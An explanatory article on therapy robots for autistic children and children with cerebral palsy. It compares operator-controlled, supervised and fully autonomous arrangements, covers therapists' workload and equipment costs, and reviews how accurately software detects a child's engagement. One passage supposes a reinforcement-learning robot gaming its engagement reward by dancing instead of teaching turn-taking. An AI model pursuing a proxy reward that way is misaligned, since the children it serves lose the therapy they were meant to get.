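# Should therapy robots respond to children without a human operator?

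## What are the ways of controlling a therapy robot?

In robot-assisted therapy, a robot takes part in the exercises, usually with a therapist present. These robots are a type of socially assistive robot, which helps people through speech, gesture and play rather than physical work. Researchers began trying them with autistic children in the late 1990s, and autistic children are still the usual participants. Some teams also work with children who have cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement and posture that often comes with difficulties in speech, attention and memory.

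A therapist may press a button for each line a therapy robot speaks and each gesture it makes. A program may run the whole exercise, or it may propose each response and let the therapist decide. The child may not be able to tell these arrangements apart, and research papers often don't distinguish them clearly either. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) examined 500 articles on robot autonomy, of which 238 used "autonomous" or a related word without defining it.

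### The robots and the sessions

NAO, a small humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, appears most often. It is 58 cm tall and has 25 movable joints (Zhaisanbek, Karibzhanova and colleagues, 2025, *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*). *The use of social robots with children and young people* (Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies of robots with autistic children, 17 of which used NAO. About a quarter of the studies used animal-like robots, including a dinosaur and a mammoth.

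Engineers at the University of Hertfordshire first built the robot Kaspar in 2005. It looks like a small child with a plain face that has eyes, a nose and a mouth, but no facial hair or skin colouring. *Developing Kaspar* (Wood, Zaraki and colleagues, 2019) describes a recent model that is about 56 cm high and has touch sensors in its hands, feet, chest and face. Its makers gave it a transparent neck cover so that children would see the mechanism and think of Kaspar as a robot.

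Kouroupa and colleagues found an average of about eight sessions per child, each lasting roughly half an hour. *QAMQOR* (Rakhymbayeva, Tungatarova and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which 34 autistic children had sessions of 10 to 20 minutes with the robot NAO. The therapist picked three to six activities to suit the child and started each one by hand from a control screen. The robot sang, danced, acted out short fairy tales or asked the child to touch a named part of its body, and it praised the child's answers.

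Three exercises recur across the field. In imitation, the child copies a movement or action, such as waving goodbye or pushing a toy car. In joint attention, the child looks at whatever the partner is looking at or pointing to. In turn-taking, the child waits for the partner to make a move before making one. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes how one European project built all three from the same short round. The robot gives an instruction, waits, and then either praises the child for following it or invites another try. After three failed attempts, the therapist steps in with a prompt. The exercises get harder as the child improves. Joint attention, for example, starts with pointing, a head turn and the word "look", and ends with the head turn alone.

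### Who senses, who chooses, who acts

Each round has three steps: sensing what the child does (such as raising her arm), choosing an action (such as praising her or asking her to try again) and carrying it out (speaking the line, moving the motors). Engineers define autonomy in terms of similar steps. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* adopts an earlier definition of autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan and act towards a goal without external control. Choosing an action is also called action selection, and most of the disagreement about therapy robots is about who should do it.

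In teleoperation, a human operator controls the robot, whether or not the child knows. Wizard of Oz is teleoperation in which the operator usually stays out of sight, so that the robot seems to act by itself. Semi-autonomy is any arrangement in which a person and software share control. Supervised autonomy is a stricter form in which software proposes each response and a therapist can approve, change or stop it. Under full autonomy, software senses the child and chooses every response, without an operator or therapist intervening during the session.

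| Arrangement | Senses the child | Chooses the response | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Operator | Operator | Robot, on command |
| Wizard of Oz | Operator, usually out of sight | Operator | Robot, on command |
| Semi-autonomy | Part operator, part software | Part operator, part software | Robot, partly on command |
| Supervised autonomy | Software, while a therapist watches | Software proposes, therapist can overrule | Robot |
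| Full autonomy | Software | Software | Robot |

A person teleoperating the robot Kaspar presses a key to play a stored behaviour, which is a file of motor positions with a sound recording attached. Teleoperation seldom involves steering each joint. An operator can instead talk through the robot live. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* (Maure and Bruno, 2025) mentions a study in which a caregiver answered autistic children this way, much as in an ordinary session.

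Supervision also varies in how much the robot can do without approval. Kaspar's newer software recognises a toy by its colour, selects a behaviour that fits the state of the game and displays its name on a screen. The robot does nothing until the operator approves the suggestion or picks the alternative beside it. The NAO robot in *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA* is supervised less closely. It acts on its own reading of the child's emotion and shows that reading in the colour of its eyes, and a therapist who disagrees takes over with a numeric keypad. A timed veto falls between these two approaches. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses a general ten-level scale of automation that includes this option. At level 4, the machine suggests an action and the person remains free to choose another.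 At level 6, the machine gives the person a limited time to object before it acts.

Kaspar has used most of these arrangements. The 2005 robot relied entirely on remote control. Its successor played a fully autonomous game with children who wore motion-sensing game controllers on their arms. Wood and colleagues report that pairs of children cooperated better after the study. However, the rigid rules excluded children with greater difficulties, who needed an adult to adjust the game during play, and the controllers slipped and were distracting. The team abandoned full automation for semi-autonomous versions. The developers were judging their own robot, and they did not run a trial comparing the arrangements.

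A robot can count as fully autonomous without artificial intelligence. Maure and Bruno classify a robot as fully autonomous if no person handles any of its sensing or acting during the session, and they explicitly include robots with hand-written behaviours. A NAO that recites a fixed sequence of exercises with no camera running therefore falls into the same class as one that watches the child and adapts. Kim and colleagues distinguish such robots by measuring the operator's absence separately from the robot's own goal-directed contribution, and by separating what people do before a session from what they do during it. Whoever writes a script makes all the choices before the session. Zhaisanbek and colleagues call static scripts "low autonomy", so the same robot can be at the top of one published scale and the bottom of another. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical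 care, recommends replacing the single label with a description of what the robot senses and does, what the software recommends, how far the work can run without input, and who can override it.

### A child turns away

Suppose that a NAO robot is leading an imitation game. It lifts both arms to a burst of music and says, "Now you." The child turns away and covers their ears. In a real joint-attention trial with NAO, listed in a review by Kouroupa and colleagues, three children left at the first session because they were upset. Most of the studies in the review did not report on adverse events.

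A human operator can notice that something is bothering the child, and may guess that it is the noise, cut the music and have the robot lower its arms. If the console has a stop button, this takes perhaps a second or two. Otherwise, the operator must type a new line or let the current behaviour finish. Maure and Bruno put the longest acceptable delay in human-robot interaction at about one second, so the operator has little time to find the right key. A Wizard of Oz operator makes the same decision but may have a poorer view from behind a screen or through a camera. If a therapist sitting beside the child wants the robot to be quiet, the therapist has to tell the operator.

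The parts of a semi-autonomous robot may respond separately. If the operator controls speech and the software controls movement, the robot can stop talking immediately while its arms continue the routine.

Under supervised autonomy, the software first classifies what the child did. In the round that Billing and colleagues describe, it can record only that the child did the movement or did not. It would probably score the turned back as a miss and propose another try. If the movement to copy were hands on head, it might even propose praise for covered ears. The therapist can see what is wrong and overrule the proposal. A distracted therapist leaves the child waiting if the robot needs approval to act, as Kaspar does, but lets the music start again if the robot acts unless vetoed within a set time.

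A fully autonomous robot relies entirely on its software to detect how the child is responding. If the designers foresaw the situation and the cameras pick it up, the robot can fall silent faster than a person could press a key. Otherwise, it repeats the exercise. The joint-attention trial with the three distressed children shows how this kind of control works when it goes as planned. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* reports that NAO gave recorded verbal prompts, turned its head and pointed, and that a ten-second video clip started as a reward once the system registered that the child had succeeded. The clip also started when the prompts ran out, so the routine could end even if the child never looked. The paper describes no way for the system to respond to a child who wants the robot to stop. A robot running a fixed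 script can't respond to the child at all, because it senses nothing and simply moves to the next exercise.

In any of these cases, an adult in the room can comfort the child or switch the robot off. A session without an operator can still have an adult present, so evidence about sessions without an operator is not enough to draw conclusions about sessions without an adult, or vice versa.

### How common each arrangement is

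Maure and Bruno provide the broadest recent count. Of 70 studies from January 2019 to July 2023, 68.6% used fully autonomous robots, 17.1% semi-autonomous ones and 14.3% robots with no autonomy. These figures overstate how common autonomy is in therapy with children. The search required the words "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence", which favours automated systems. The sample also covers all ages and many uses besides therapy, including robot waiters and museum guides. Adults between 25 and 64 took part in 47.1% of the studies, school-age children in 22.9% and preschoolers in 15.7%.

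Maure and Bruno answer the objection about search terms by citing an earlier review that used neutral terms and still found that most robots were fully autonomous. That is a fair defence of their claim about the field as a whole, but it does not address the mix of ages and uses. Their coding rules also favour a finding of full autonomy. They count a task as automated if software can handle it, even if a person has the option of taking over. A therapist who chooses the activity does not reduce the robot's autonomy, provided that the robot then performs each action unaided. They also leave out any sense the robot lacks, so a robot that takes its input from taps on a tablet, and could not register a child saying "too loud", can still score as fully autonomous. Among their studies with school-age or younger children, only 10% automated the robot's hearing, while in 30% a person listened for the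 robot and in 60% the robot did not use hearing. Full autonomy was also more common in laboratory studies (82.6%) than in studies in schools, homes, clinics and other everyday places (62.2%).

The results differ in reviews that cover only children in therapy. Zhaisanbek and colleagues looked at 20 studies on cerebral palsy and counted ten as therapist-led, nine as mixed and two as autonomous or unspecified. These counts add up to 21, and they do not explain the extra one. In the mixed studies, therapists typically chose the goals and settings, and the robot then led the exercises and gave feedback. Some of the labels are questionable or inconsistent. They list a stuffed-animal robot that a therapist controlled in "wizard mode" as semi-autonomous, though most engineers would call it teleoperated, and they rate one NAO robot that followed a script as high in autonomy and others as low. Even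 allowing for these problems, robots rarely ran whole sessions alone.

The pattern is similar in autism research, where an adult took part along with the child and the robot in 38 of the 40 studies that Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed. In a typical session, that adult controlled the robot from a laptop. Only two studies had a fully autonomous robot play with the child without an adult's guidance. The review covers studies only up to April 2021, so it doesn't show whether newer software has changed this practice, but therapists in Rakhymbayeva and colleagues' more recent sessions still launched activities by hand.

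The person operating the robot is often not a therapist. Among the 22 studies with an operator in Maure and Bruno's sample, the operators were researchers in 40.9%, the robot's own target users in 36.4% and professionals in the field in 22.7%. The target users include children who steered a robot along a path as a lesson in planning, which is very different from controlling a therapy session, and the professionals include hotel staff and police officers as well as therapists. Kouroupa and colleagues found that the adults who played alongside autistic children were researchers in 26 of 40 studies, psychologists or psychotherapists in ten and a parent in one. Most of the literature on human control is therefore based on people who knew the robot well and had no caseload.

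## What does operating a robot demand of a therapist?

A group at the Colorado School of Mines has studied people who operate robots in everyday therapy and teaching, analysing one charity's control logs and interviewing nine operators. These operators are part of a small group of early users, but their experience shows what the work is like when no research team is operating the robot.

### Writing the robot's lines

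The charity Fine Art Miracles runs eight-week programmes for children with special needs at their schools. Once a week, a therapist sits in a circle with the children for 45 minutes and controls a robot from a tablet. The tablet runs Peerbots, a free program with on-screen buttons that each make the robot speak a stored line. Someone has to type those lines before the session, including replies to whatever the children might say.

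*Analyzing Teleoperation Interface Usage of Robots in Therapy for Children with Autism* (Elbeleidy, Rosen and colleagues, 2021) covers the lines from sessions with two groups of autistic children aged six to nine. The prepared files contained 512 different lines, and the session logs contained 486. The paper doesn't report how many lines appear in both, so it's impossible to tell from the counts how much of the preparation went unused.

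Three coders sorted the lines by purpose. Some taught the lesson, and others greeted the children or asked how they were. Praise and criticism made up 18% of the prepared lines and 15% of those the robot spoke. Other lines brought attention back to the topic when it wandered. The last group were stalling lines, such as "Good question let me think about that", for remarks the therapist had not planned for.

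The files show where operating the robot is awkward. Most are named with a lesson topic and a date, which suggests that the therapist wrote them for particular sessions. One file has "great" and "good job" next to each other and "awesome" further down, probably so that the therapist can always find some praise quickly. Greetings come with a range of replies, because a child may answer "How are you?" in many ways. Lesson questions come with little except simple praise or criticism, so the therapist has to stall or type when a child gives an unexpected answer. The therapist seldom used a line twice in one session, apart from praise and follow-up questions.

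These difficulties are inferred from what the robot said. The logs contain nothing that the children or the therapist said aloud. They record the time between button presses, but the paper gives no figures for it. The paper describes the data as "a therapist's usage", so the patterns may reflect one person's habits.

In *Beyond the Session*, Elbeleidy, Mott and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who had used robots with neurodivergent children, a term that covers autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and other neurological differences. Six were therapists, one was a child development specialist, and two had no credentials as therapists or teachers but had run robot sessions for five to ten years.

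The researchers used these interviews to describe therapy as two cycles, one inside the other. In the outer cycle, which takes weeks or months, the therapist assesses the child, agrees goals with parents, teachers and sometimes an insurer, prepares activities and reviews progress. In the inner cycle, which takes minutes, the therapist watches the child during a session, judges what the child needs and chooses what to do next. Therapists can make up their own sentences on the spot, but they usually have to prepare a robot's sentences in advance, so part of the inner cycle's work moves to the outer one.

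Alissa, a behaviour technician (the names are pseudonyms), prepared a game about colours and typed in unusual ones, such as magenta, in case a child asked for them. She also loaded two books into the robot so a child could choose between them. If the child wanted a different book, Alissa would say the robot was tired, then ask to borrow the book and prepare it for a later session.

Operators sort the robot's lines into groups of buttons called palettes. Blanche, a dance and movement therapist, kept separate palettes for opening a session, closing it and moving between activities. Jaclyn, who leads an organisation that uses robots, put all the lines in one list in the order of the session. Others grouped lines by purpose, such as feedback or redirection. A larger stock of lines covers more situations but takes longer to search, and Blanche described scrolling through screens to find a line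 that was already there. Therapists also over-prepare for sessions without robots. Blanche, for example, brings about 85 minutes of music to a session of 45 minutes to an hour. Preparing for a robot takes more detail, because it can say only what someone has typed.

### Finding the right line in time

Operators have a lot to watch besides the tablet. Alissa recalled a home session with a stressed parent and renovation work around the child. Greg, a behaviour interventionist who later founded a robotics company, said flickering lights, hunger or a quarrel with a sibling could explain a child's behaviour. The operator has to notice all this, decide what the robot should say and find the right button.

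Emily, an occupational therapist, found keeping up with the conversation the hardest part of operating the robot, especially when she had to type a new line. Greg described scanning the screen for a button while a teachable moment passed. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) cites research that found a usual gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers. Maure and Bruno give a limit of one second for robots, but that still leaves the operator little time to search a palette.

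Operators therefore write lines that cover the delay. Emily had a button that made the robot say "Hmmmm" and ask for time to think. Alissa had one that made the robot announce a nap, which she pressed when the battery fell to about 10%. Battery life may be the easiest of these problems to fix. The first Kaspar ran for about two hours on a charge, while Wood and colleagues report up to seven for a later model. But Isaac, one of the two operators without credentials, found that batteries held less charge as the robots aged.

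Most operators still thought the robot was worth the trouble. Emily called it an "added step" that gave her more to keep track of, but did not see it as a hindrance. Holly, the child development specialist, said most children forgive an imperfect performance. All nine thought a robot helped children feel safe. Emily said this was because an adult is bigger and older and watches the child's every move, whereas a robot is less intimidating.

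These opinions come from people who kept using the robots. The researchers found them through a collaborator who builds these robots, and 13 of the 22 people they approached did not take part. Greg had seen many therapists give up before they mastered the controls. The operators were also comparing sessions with a robot to sessions without one, so their answers don't show whether they would prefer a robot that chose what to say, or whether children would do as well with it.

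Therapists new to robots struggle more with the controls. For *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, Mott (2024) had five therapists who had never operated a robot try the Peerbots controls in a simulated remote appointment, during online group sessions of about 90 minutes. They quickly saw why children might like the robot, but they found its controls confusing and slow to learn. Each therapist attended only one session, so the tests can't show how long these difficulties last. Among the experienced operators, Isaac remembered finding the work tedious at first but later wrote lines easily during sessions, and Jaclyn found writing them easy with practice.

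### Preparation outside paid hours

Learning the controls and typing the lines take time that an employer may not pay for. In *The Invisible Labor of Authoring Dialogue for Teleoperated Socially Assistive Robots*, Elbeleidy, Reddy and Williams draw on the same nine interviews to argue that this is invisible labour, meaning work that a job requires but that managers overlook or leave unpaid. They reason that operators cannot run a session without prepared lines, and American therapists generally earn money only for hours spent with clients, so therapists write the lines in their own time. The researchers add that most of these workers are women in jobs that already pay women less than men.

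The interviews support the first step well. Operators share files with colleagues, but they still have to adapt the lines to each child, which limits the work that sharing saves. When a child liked Lego, Isaac looked up facts about it and programmed them into the robot.

The second step has weaker support because it relies on general pay practices, and none of the interview quotations concern the operators' own pay. In the earlier paper, Greg describes spending 90 minutes of a typical two-hour appointment on therapy and 15 minutes at each end on documentation, which suggests that some employers do allow time for related work. The burden is real, but its size is unknown because Elbeleidy and colleagues did not measure how many hours operators spend on writing. They ask future researchers to do so.

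Giving the robot full autonomy would not remove this work entirely. According to the paper, developers of autonomous robots must build the therapeutic content into the software, usually with help from therapists. The writing then falls to people whose employers pay them for it, but who are less likely to know that a particular child likes Lego. For operated robots, the paper proposes better writing tools, libraries of shared lines with payment for contributors, and laws that count this preparation as work.

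### One adult or two

Wood and colleagues, who developed the robot Kaspar, object more strongly to operator control. They argue that an operator who runs every behaviour must divide attention between the child and the robot, and that the mental workload makes this "unsustainable" over long periods. Their newer games made the problem worse because the operator also has to follow what Kaspar can see. These games teach children that another person may see something different from what they see, and the child plays by moving toys into and out of the robot's view.

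The interviews support the point about divided attention but not the conclusion as a general rule, since two of the operators had worked with robots for at least five years and Fine Art Miracles had used them for seven. Those operators mostly controlled speech, often in weekly group sessions. Kaspar's games also depend on well-timed movements, and a therapist with several such sessions a day might well tire of them. Wood and colleagues did not measure workload themselves but cited earlier work. They favour software that proposes behaviours for the adult to approve. When they tried this with four autistic children at a school, they checked whether the software could keep up with the games but did not report measuring whether it reduced the adult's work.

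If a therapist can't manage both the child and the controls, a second adult can operate the tablet. A half-hour session then takes an hour of adult time, not counting preparation. The wage cost depends on whether the second adult is a therapist, an assistant or a volunteer, and the interview study does not estimate it. Dividing the work can also make the robot less responsive. Miniota and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one operator who controlled both speech and movement got better results than two who split them. A therapist working with a separate operator faces a similar coordination problem.

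### Lighter controls

Elbeleidy and colleagues reply that therapists are struggling with poor tools. They want one screen for writing lines and a simpler one for the session. Praise and stalling lines should always be easy to reach, whichever palette is open, and lines that redirect attention might have their own view. A line could contain a blank for the child's name or favourite colour, so that the therapist needn't rewrite it for each child. After a question, the program could suggest likely next lines. In the 2021 log analysis, they add that suggestions might let less experienced therapists, or even parents, operate a robot. They base these proposals closely on the difficulties they found, but have not tested whether the changes reduce the load.

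Miniota and colleagues compared three interfaces for operating a robot, though with adults and outside therapy. Five operators, all new to controlling robots, held five-minute conversations about ethical dilemmas through Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Each operator spoke with five people, for a total of 75 conversations. The most restricted interface gave the operator video, an automatic transcript of the other person's words, and buttons with prepared lines. The second added live sound. The third was a virtual-reality headset that passed the operator's own voice, gaze, and facial expressions to the robot.

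The restricted interface produced the longest silences. The headset produced the smoothest conversations, and the people talking to the robot preferred it, but it was the most demanding for operators. Those operators had all performed in public, in fields such as theatre and dance, so a therapist without that experience might find the headset even harder to use. A therapist wearing one would also have trouble sitting beside a child and comforting them. The second interface is the closest match to most therapy sessions, where the operator can already hear the child.

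Software can also do some of the writing. Miniota and colleagues had ChatGPT draft their robot's arguments and Gemini add facial expressions, then revised both by hand. A therapist could prepare a session the same way, editing lines instead of writing them. The study did not compare AI-drafted lines with lines written from scratch, so it doesn't show how much time this would save.

Mishra, Welch and Popa (2024), in *Human-mediated Large Language Models for Robotic Intervention in Children with Autism*, moved the drafting into the session. Their software uses two small language models, GPT-2 and BART, to write a short social situation, a question about it and three possible answers. The therapist reads these on a screen and accepts or rejects them. If they are accepted, a NAO robot speaks the situation and the question, and the therapist marks the child's reply as right, wrong or missing.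 The robot praises a right answer. Otherwise, it repeats the question and offers the three answers. If that fails too, the cycle begins again.

Four specialists each tried the system for ten minutes with a researcher who played the child. They then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental and physical demands of a task, the time pressure, their effort and their frustration. They reported no increase on any of these compared with a session without a robot. This measurement of workload is weak because four people are too few to rule out a real increase, and an adult actor is unlikely to cover their ears or walk away, as a child might. The study also didn't compare the system with a robot controlled by ordinary buttons, so it doesn't show that drafting makes an operator's job easier. Newer language models would probably write better questions, but the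 therapist would still have to read each one while the child waited.

### What the equipment costs

Even without better controls, operated robots have an advantage in cost. In their interview paper, Elbeleidy and colleagues argue that autonomous robots usually cost much more because someone must pay for the software, the experts whose knowledge goes into it and the sensors that detect what the child is doing. An operated robot doesn't need those sensors because the operator can see and hear the child. According to Mott, a Peerbots robot needs only a soft body, a phone or tablet inside it to provide the face and voice, and a second tablet for the operator. Many schools and clinics already own such devices.

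Kaspar's history supports the point about sensors. Its designers aimed to build the remote-controlled 2005 model for less than €2,000. For a series of seven robots in 2011, simpler touch sensors helped keep the cost of parts below the same figure. Neither amount includes the labour of building and maintaining the robots. Elbeleidy and colleagues give no prices for an operated and an autonomous version of the same robot, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

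The saving also shrinks with use, because a clinic buys the equipment once but pays for an operator's time at every session. To take invented figures, if autonomy added €5,000 to the price of a robot and a separate operator cost €20 per session, the autonomous robot would become cheaper after 250 sessions, provided its upkeep cost no more. The comparison changes if the therapist operates the robot alone, because the extra cost is then mainly preparation. It also changes if an autonomous robot still needs an adult in the room, because removing the operator's controls then frees the adult's attention but doesn't reduce the clinic's spending on wages.

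## How well can a robot read a child and choose a response by itself?

When nobody operates the robot, software has to work out what the child is doing and decide how the robot should respond. Current software can find a toy pear on a table fairly reliably. It is much less reliable at judging engagement, meaning how much a child pays attention to an activity and takes part in it. In a 2026 test with 34 autistic children, programs were little better at this than making the same guess every time.

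### From camera to response

Researchers at the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) designed the robot EmoRobCare for autistic children who often speak little and need a lot of structure. It is 30 cm tall and has a camera, a microphone in its chest and a screen for a face. In *EMOROBCARE*, Cooper, Pou and colleagues (2025) describe a game they first built on a virtual version of the robot. A therapist starts the game from a touchscreen. A tablet then shows a picture of a fruit, such as a pear, and the robot asks the child to find the matching toy. The child can answer aloud, press a yes or no button, or point. The robot praises a correct answer and gives a hint after a wrong one.

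A robot needs a chain of programs to respond to a pointing finger. The camera supplies a grid of coloured dots, and the microphone supplies a sound wave. Software turns these into features, which are measurements it can compare from one moment to the next. It tracks posture by marking the positions of the joints and of points on the face. MediaPipe, one of two such programs that Rakhymbayeva and colleagues used in their NAO sessions, looks for 468 points on the face, 33 on the body and 42 on the hands. To track gaze, software estimates the direction of the head and eyes. For speech, it measures qualities such as pitch and loudness, and a speech recogniser converts the sound into text.

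The software then uses the features to estimate what the child is doing or feeling. To check whether the child is pointing at the pear, EmoRobCare's software extends a line in the direction of the child's finger and forearm and tests whether it meets the pear. Engagement and sadness can't be detected with such simple geometry, so those estimates usually come from a classifier, a program that has learned from examples labelled by people. A classifier can also give a probability, such as a 70% chance that the child is engaged.

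The software chooses an action as its last step, and the speaker, screen and motors carry it out. A mistake in an earlier step affects the steps after it. If the child says "pear" and the speech recogniser outputs "bear", the robot will give the wrong response even if the rest of the software works perfectly.

*Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction* (Cano, Vásconez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of children with physical robots, about two-thirds of them on autism. Of these, 72 used body movement, gesture or posture, 68 used the face, and only 18 used bodily signals such as heart rate. Machine learning was used in 21. Most commonly, people judged a child's response by watching and coding the behaviour. Much of what researchers know about reading children around robots therefore comes from human observers, who had more time to interpret behaviour than a robot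 has during a game.

EmoRobCare's fruit detector worked well under good conditions. Cooper and colleagues trained it on 378 images and tested it on 53 others, all showing the same five toys. It found 88% of the toys, and 91% of its detections were correct. A general-purpose detector without that training found only 54%, or 60% when the researchers added the toy's colour to its instructions. Training on the exact toys helps a lot because a plastic pear looks much the same at every session.

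### Rules, learned policies and expected utility

Once the software has an estimate, the simplest way to choose a response is a fixed rule, such as "if the child copied the movement, give praise". *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) describes a module that uses such rules to select a facial expression or phrase based on the child's emotion or physical behaviour, such as a friendly touch or a blow. The designers kept the reactions simple and had a therapist supervise because a response that suits most children may be wrong for a particular child's therapy.

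A therapist can read fixed rules before a session and predict what the robot will do. But the designers have to foresee every situation, like that of the child who covered their ears.

A learned policy replaces the handwritten rules with a mapping from situations to actions that the software learns from data. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and increasingly chooses those that earned more. It might learn, for example, that one child tries harder after music than after spoken praise. Cano and colleagues found that robots for children rarely use this method, and therapy provides little data for it. Autism studies typically run for eight sessions, which at 40 turns a session would give 320 turns with each child, and in some of those turns the software would have to try responses that turn out badly.

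Choosing a reward for the software is also difficult. If the software is rewarded whenever the child seems engaged, every error in the engagement estimate trains it on false information. Even with a perfect estimate, it could learn the wrong behavior, because the easiest way to keep a child's attention may be for the robot to keep dancing, when the session is meant to teach the child to wait for a turn.

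Expected utility makes the trade-offs explicit. The designers list the states the child might be in and give each action a number, its utility, for how good it would be in each state. The software then calculates:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | e) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an action, *s* is a possible state of the child and *e* is the evidence from the sensors. P(s | e) is the probability of that state given the evidence, and U(a, s) is the utility of the action in that state. For each action, the software multiplies the utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

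Suppose a child has just moved during an imitation game, and the software estimates a 65% chance of a correct imitation, a 25% chance of a failed attempt and a 10% chance of distress. These numbers are invented.

| Action | Correct (65%) | Failed (25%) | Distressed (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 10 | −4 | −100 | −4.5 |
| Ask for another try | −8 | 5 | −100 | −13.95 |
| Stop the music and wait | −1 | −1 | 20 | 1.1 |

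The robot stops and waits, even though the child has probably succeeded, because carrying on would be so bad if the child were distressed. If the designers had scored that outcome at −10 instead of −100, the robot would have chosen praise, which would score 4.5, well above the other options. If they had left distress off the list, the software could not have considered it. The people who write the table, not the formula, decide how much a child's distress matters, and a therapist who sees only the robot's behaviour may never learn what they decided.

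According to El Periódico's *El CSIC desarrolla un robot con inteligencia emocional para apoyar terapias*, EmoRobCare's software calculates whether telling a joke, continuing a game or changing the activity would best serve its predefined goals, with the most basic goals taking priority. It also predicts how the child and the therapist might react. A good outcome raises a value that represents the robot's happiness, by more if the outcome was unexpected, and a bad one lowers it. This value alters the robot's goals and behaviour, so the same action by a child could lead to different responses on different days. That may make the robot seem livelier, but it also makes it harder for a therapist to predict.

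David Rios Insua, who co-leads the project, adds two more methods in his talk abstract *Explorations in dynamic artificial life*, reinforcement learning and "management by exception". The latter usually means that software handles routine cases and refers unusual ones to a person, which still depends on the software recognising unusual cases.

Designers could try to learn the utilities from therapists or parents by asking which of two robot behaviours they prefer. But Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that people tend to give rare bad outcomes more weight than their probability warrants, so software that assumes people follow the formula will misread their preferences. In the group's preliminary experiments on robots moving among people, a model that allowed for this tendency recovered preferences much more accurately. The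 experiments concerned collisions, but a small chance of upsetting a child is the same type of risk.

### Judging engagement

All three methods depend on the estimate they start from. An important early study was *Personalized machine learning for robot perception of affect and engagement in autism therapy* (2018), by Rudovic and colleagues. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues credit that group with showing that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) could estimate how engaged a child was from images of the child's face during robot therapy. They also warn that results in the field are hard to compare because researchers have used different children, labels and ways of testing.

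Their own study, QAMQOR, tries to fix this with a public dataset of about 47 hours of video from the project's 187 NAO sessions with children aged 3 to 12. Annotators labelled the child's engagement for every second of video. The researchers then trained seven types of machine-learning model on the positions of points on the child's face, body and hands.

The programs correctly judged whether a child was engaged 72.5% of the time on average. A program that ignored the video and always answered "engaged" would have been right about 70.3% of the time, because that is how often the children were engaged. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure because it averages the share of engaged moments recognised and the share of disengaged moments recognised. The programs averaged 52.9% on this measure, compared with 50% for guessing. When choosing among five levels of engagement, they were right 34.7%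 of the time, compared with 30.4% for always naming the most common level.

The researchers also retrained the programs to give more weight to the rarer moments when children were disengaged. This raised the balanced accuracy of the best simple-choice program from about 55% to 61%, but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 73% to 66%, which is below the fixed guess. The retrained program is probably still the better one for a therapy robot, although a buyer who compared only ordinary accuracy would choose the original, because a robot that never detects a child losing interest can't respond to it.

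Sound does not solve the problem either. *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Shrestha, Dympep and colleagues, 2026) used about 21 hours of recordings from the homes of seven autistic children aged three to seven. For a month, the children played mathematics games on a tablet while a tabletop robot encouraged them. The researchers measured 88 properties of the voices in clips of up to a second, and trained programs to use these to tell whether the child was engaged.

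The programs were scored by AUROC, which is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen engaged clip a higher score than a randomly chosen disengaged one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1. The three best programs scored between 0.594 and 0.610, so they ranked the two clips wrongly about four times in ten.

A newer model that took in the full video, the voices and the state of the game might do better than the programs in either study. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues gave their programs only the positions of points on the body, sampled once a second, and did not tune them for the best possible result. Shrestha and colleagues used only sound. Rakhymbayeva and colleagues conclude from their own programs' results that such software is not reliable enough to control how a robot adapts to a new child, and that its output would be better used as a signal to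 support a therapist's judgement.

### Why a new child is harder

A classifier learns whatever separates the engaged and disengaged moments in its training examples. If most of the children leaned towards the robot when interested, it will learn to treat leaning forward as interest. A child who listens best while rocking or looking at the floor will then count as disengaged. Autistic children differ from one another in gaze, movement and speech. The QAMQOR children also ranged from preschoolers to 12-year-olds, and 11 of them spoke while 23 did not.

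The way researchers test a program can hide this weakness. When Rakhymbayeva and colleagues split their images at random, the best program reached 80.6% accuracy on the simple choice. Under that split, the program may be tested on an image taken a second after one it trained on, in which the same child has barely moved. When they tested one of the stronger programs on children whose images were all kept out of training, its balanced accuracy was 51.6%, about what guessing would give. A clinic needs the second figure because the program will never have seen its new patients before.

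Rakhymbayeva and colleagues recommend calibrating the software to each child, but their results suggest that this may take more than a few extra recordings. When they tested their programs on held-out sessions, the training data often included the same child on other days, yet the programs did hardly any better than with completely new children. Shrestha and colleagues also trained their programs on each child's earlier sessions along with everyone else's recordings, and still scored only about 0.6. Neither group built a separate model for each child, so closer personalisation might still help. Children can also behave differently from one day to the next, and the software may have learned details of earlier sessions, such as the camera angle, along with the child's behaviour.

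Some useful signals may come from the caregiver rather than the child. In the home recordings, the child's voice indicated engagement better than the caregiver's for five of the seven children, while the caregiver's voice was the better indicator for the other two. Shrestha and colleagues think this may be because some caregivers prompted the child actively while others stayed in the background. A program that relied on a caregiver's prompting could fail when that caregiver left the room.

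### What human observers disagree about

The labels used to train and test these programs are human judgements. The three QAMQOR annotators trained together with a written manual and then labelled the same fifth of the recordings. Their agreement was 0.826 on a statistical measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually consider that good, but the annotators still disagreed about some moments. A single annotator then labelled each of the remaining recordings, so a program could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a label that another annotator would also have rejected.

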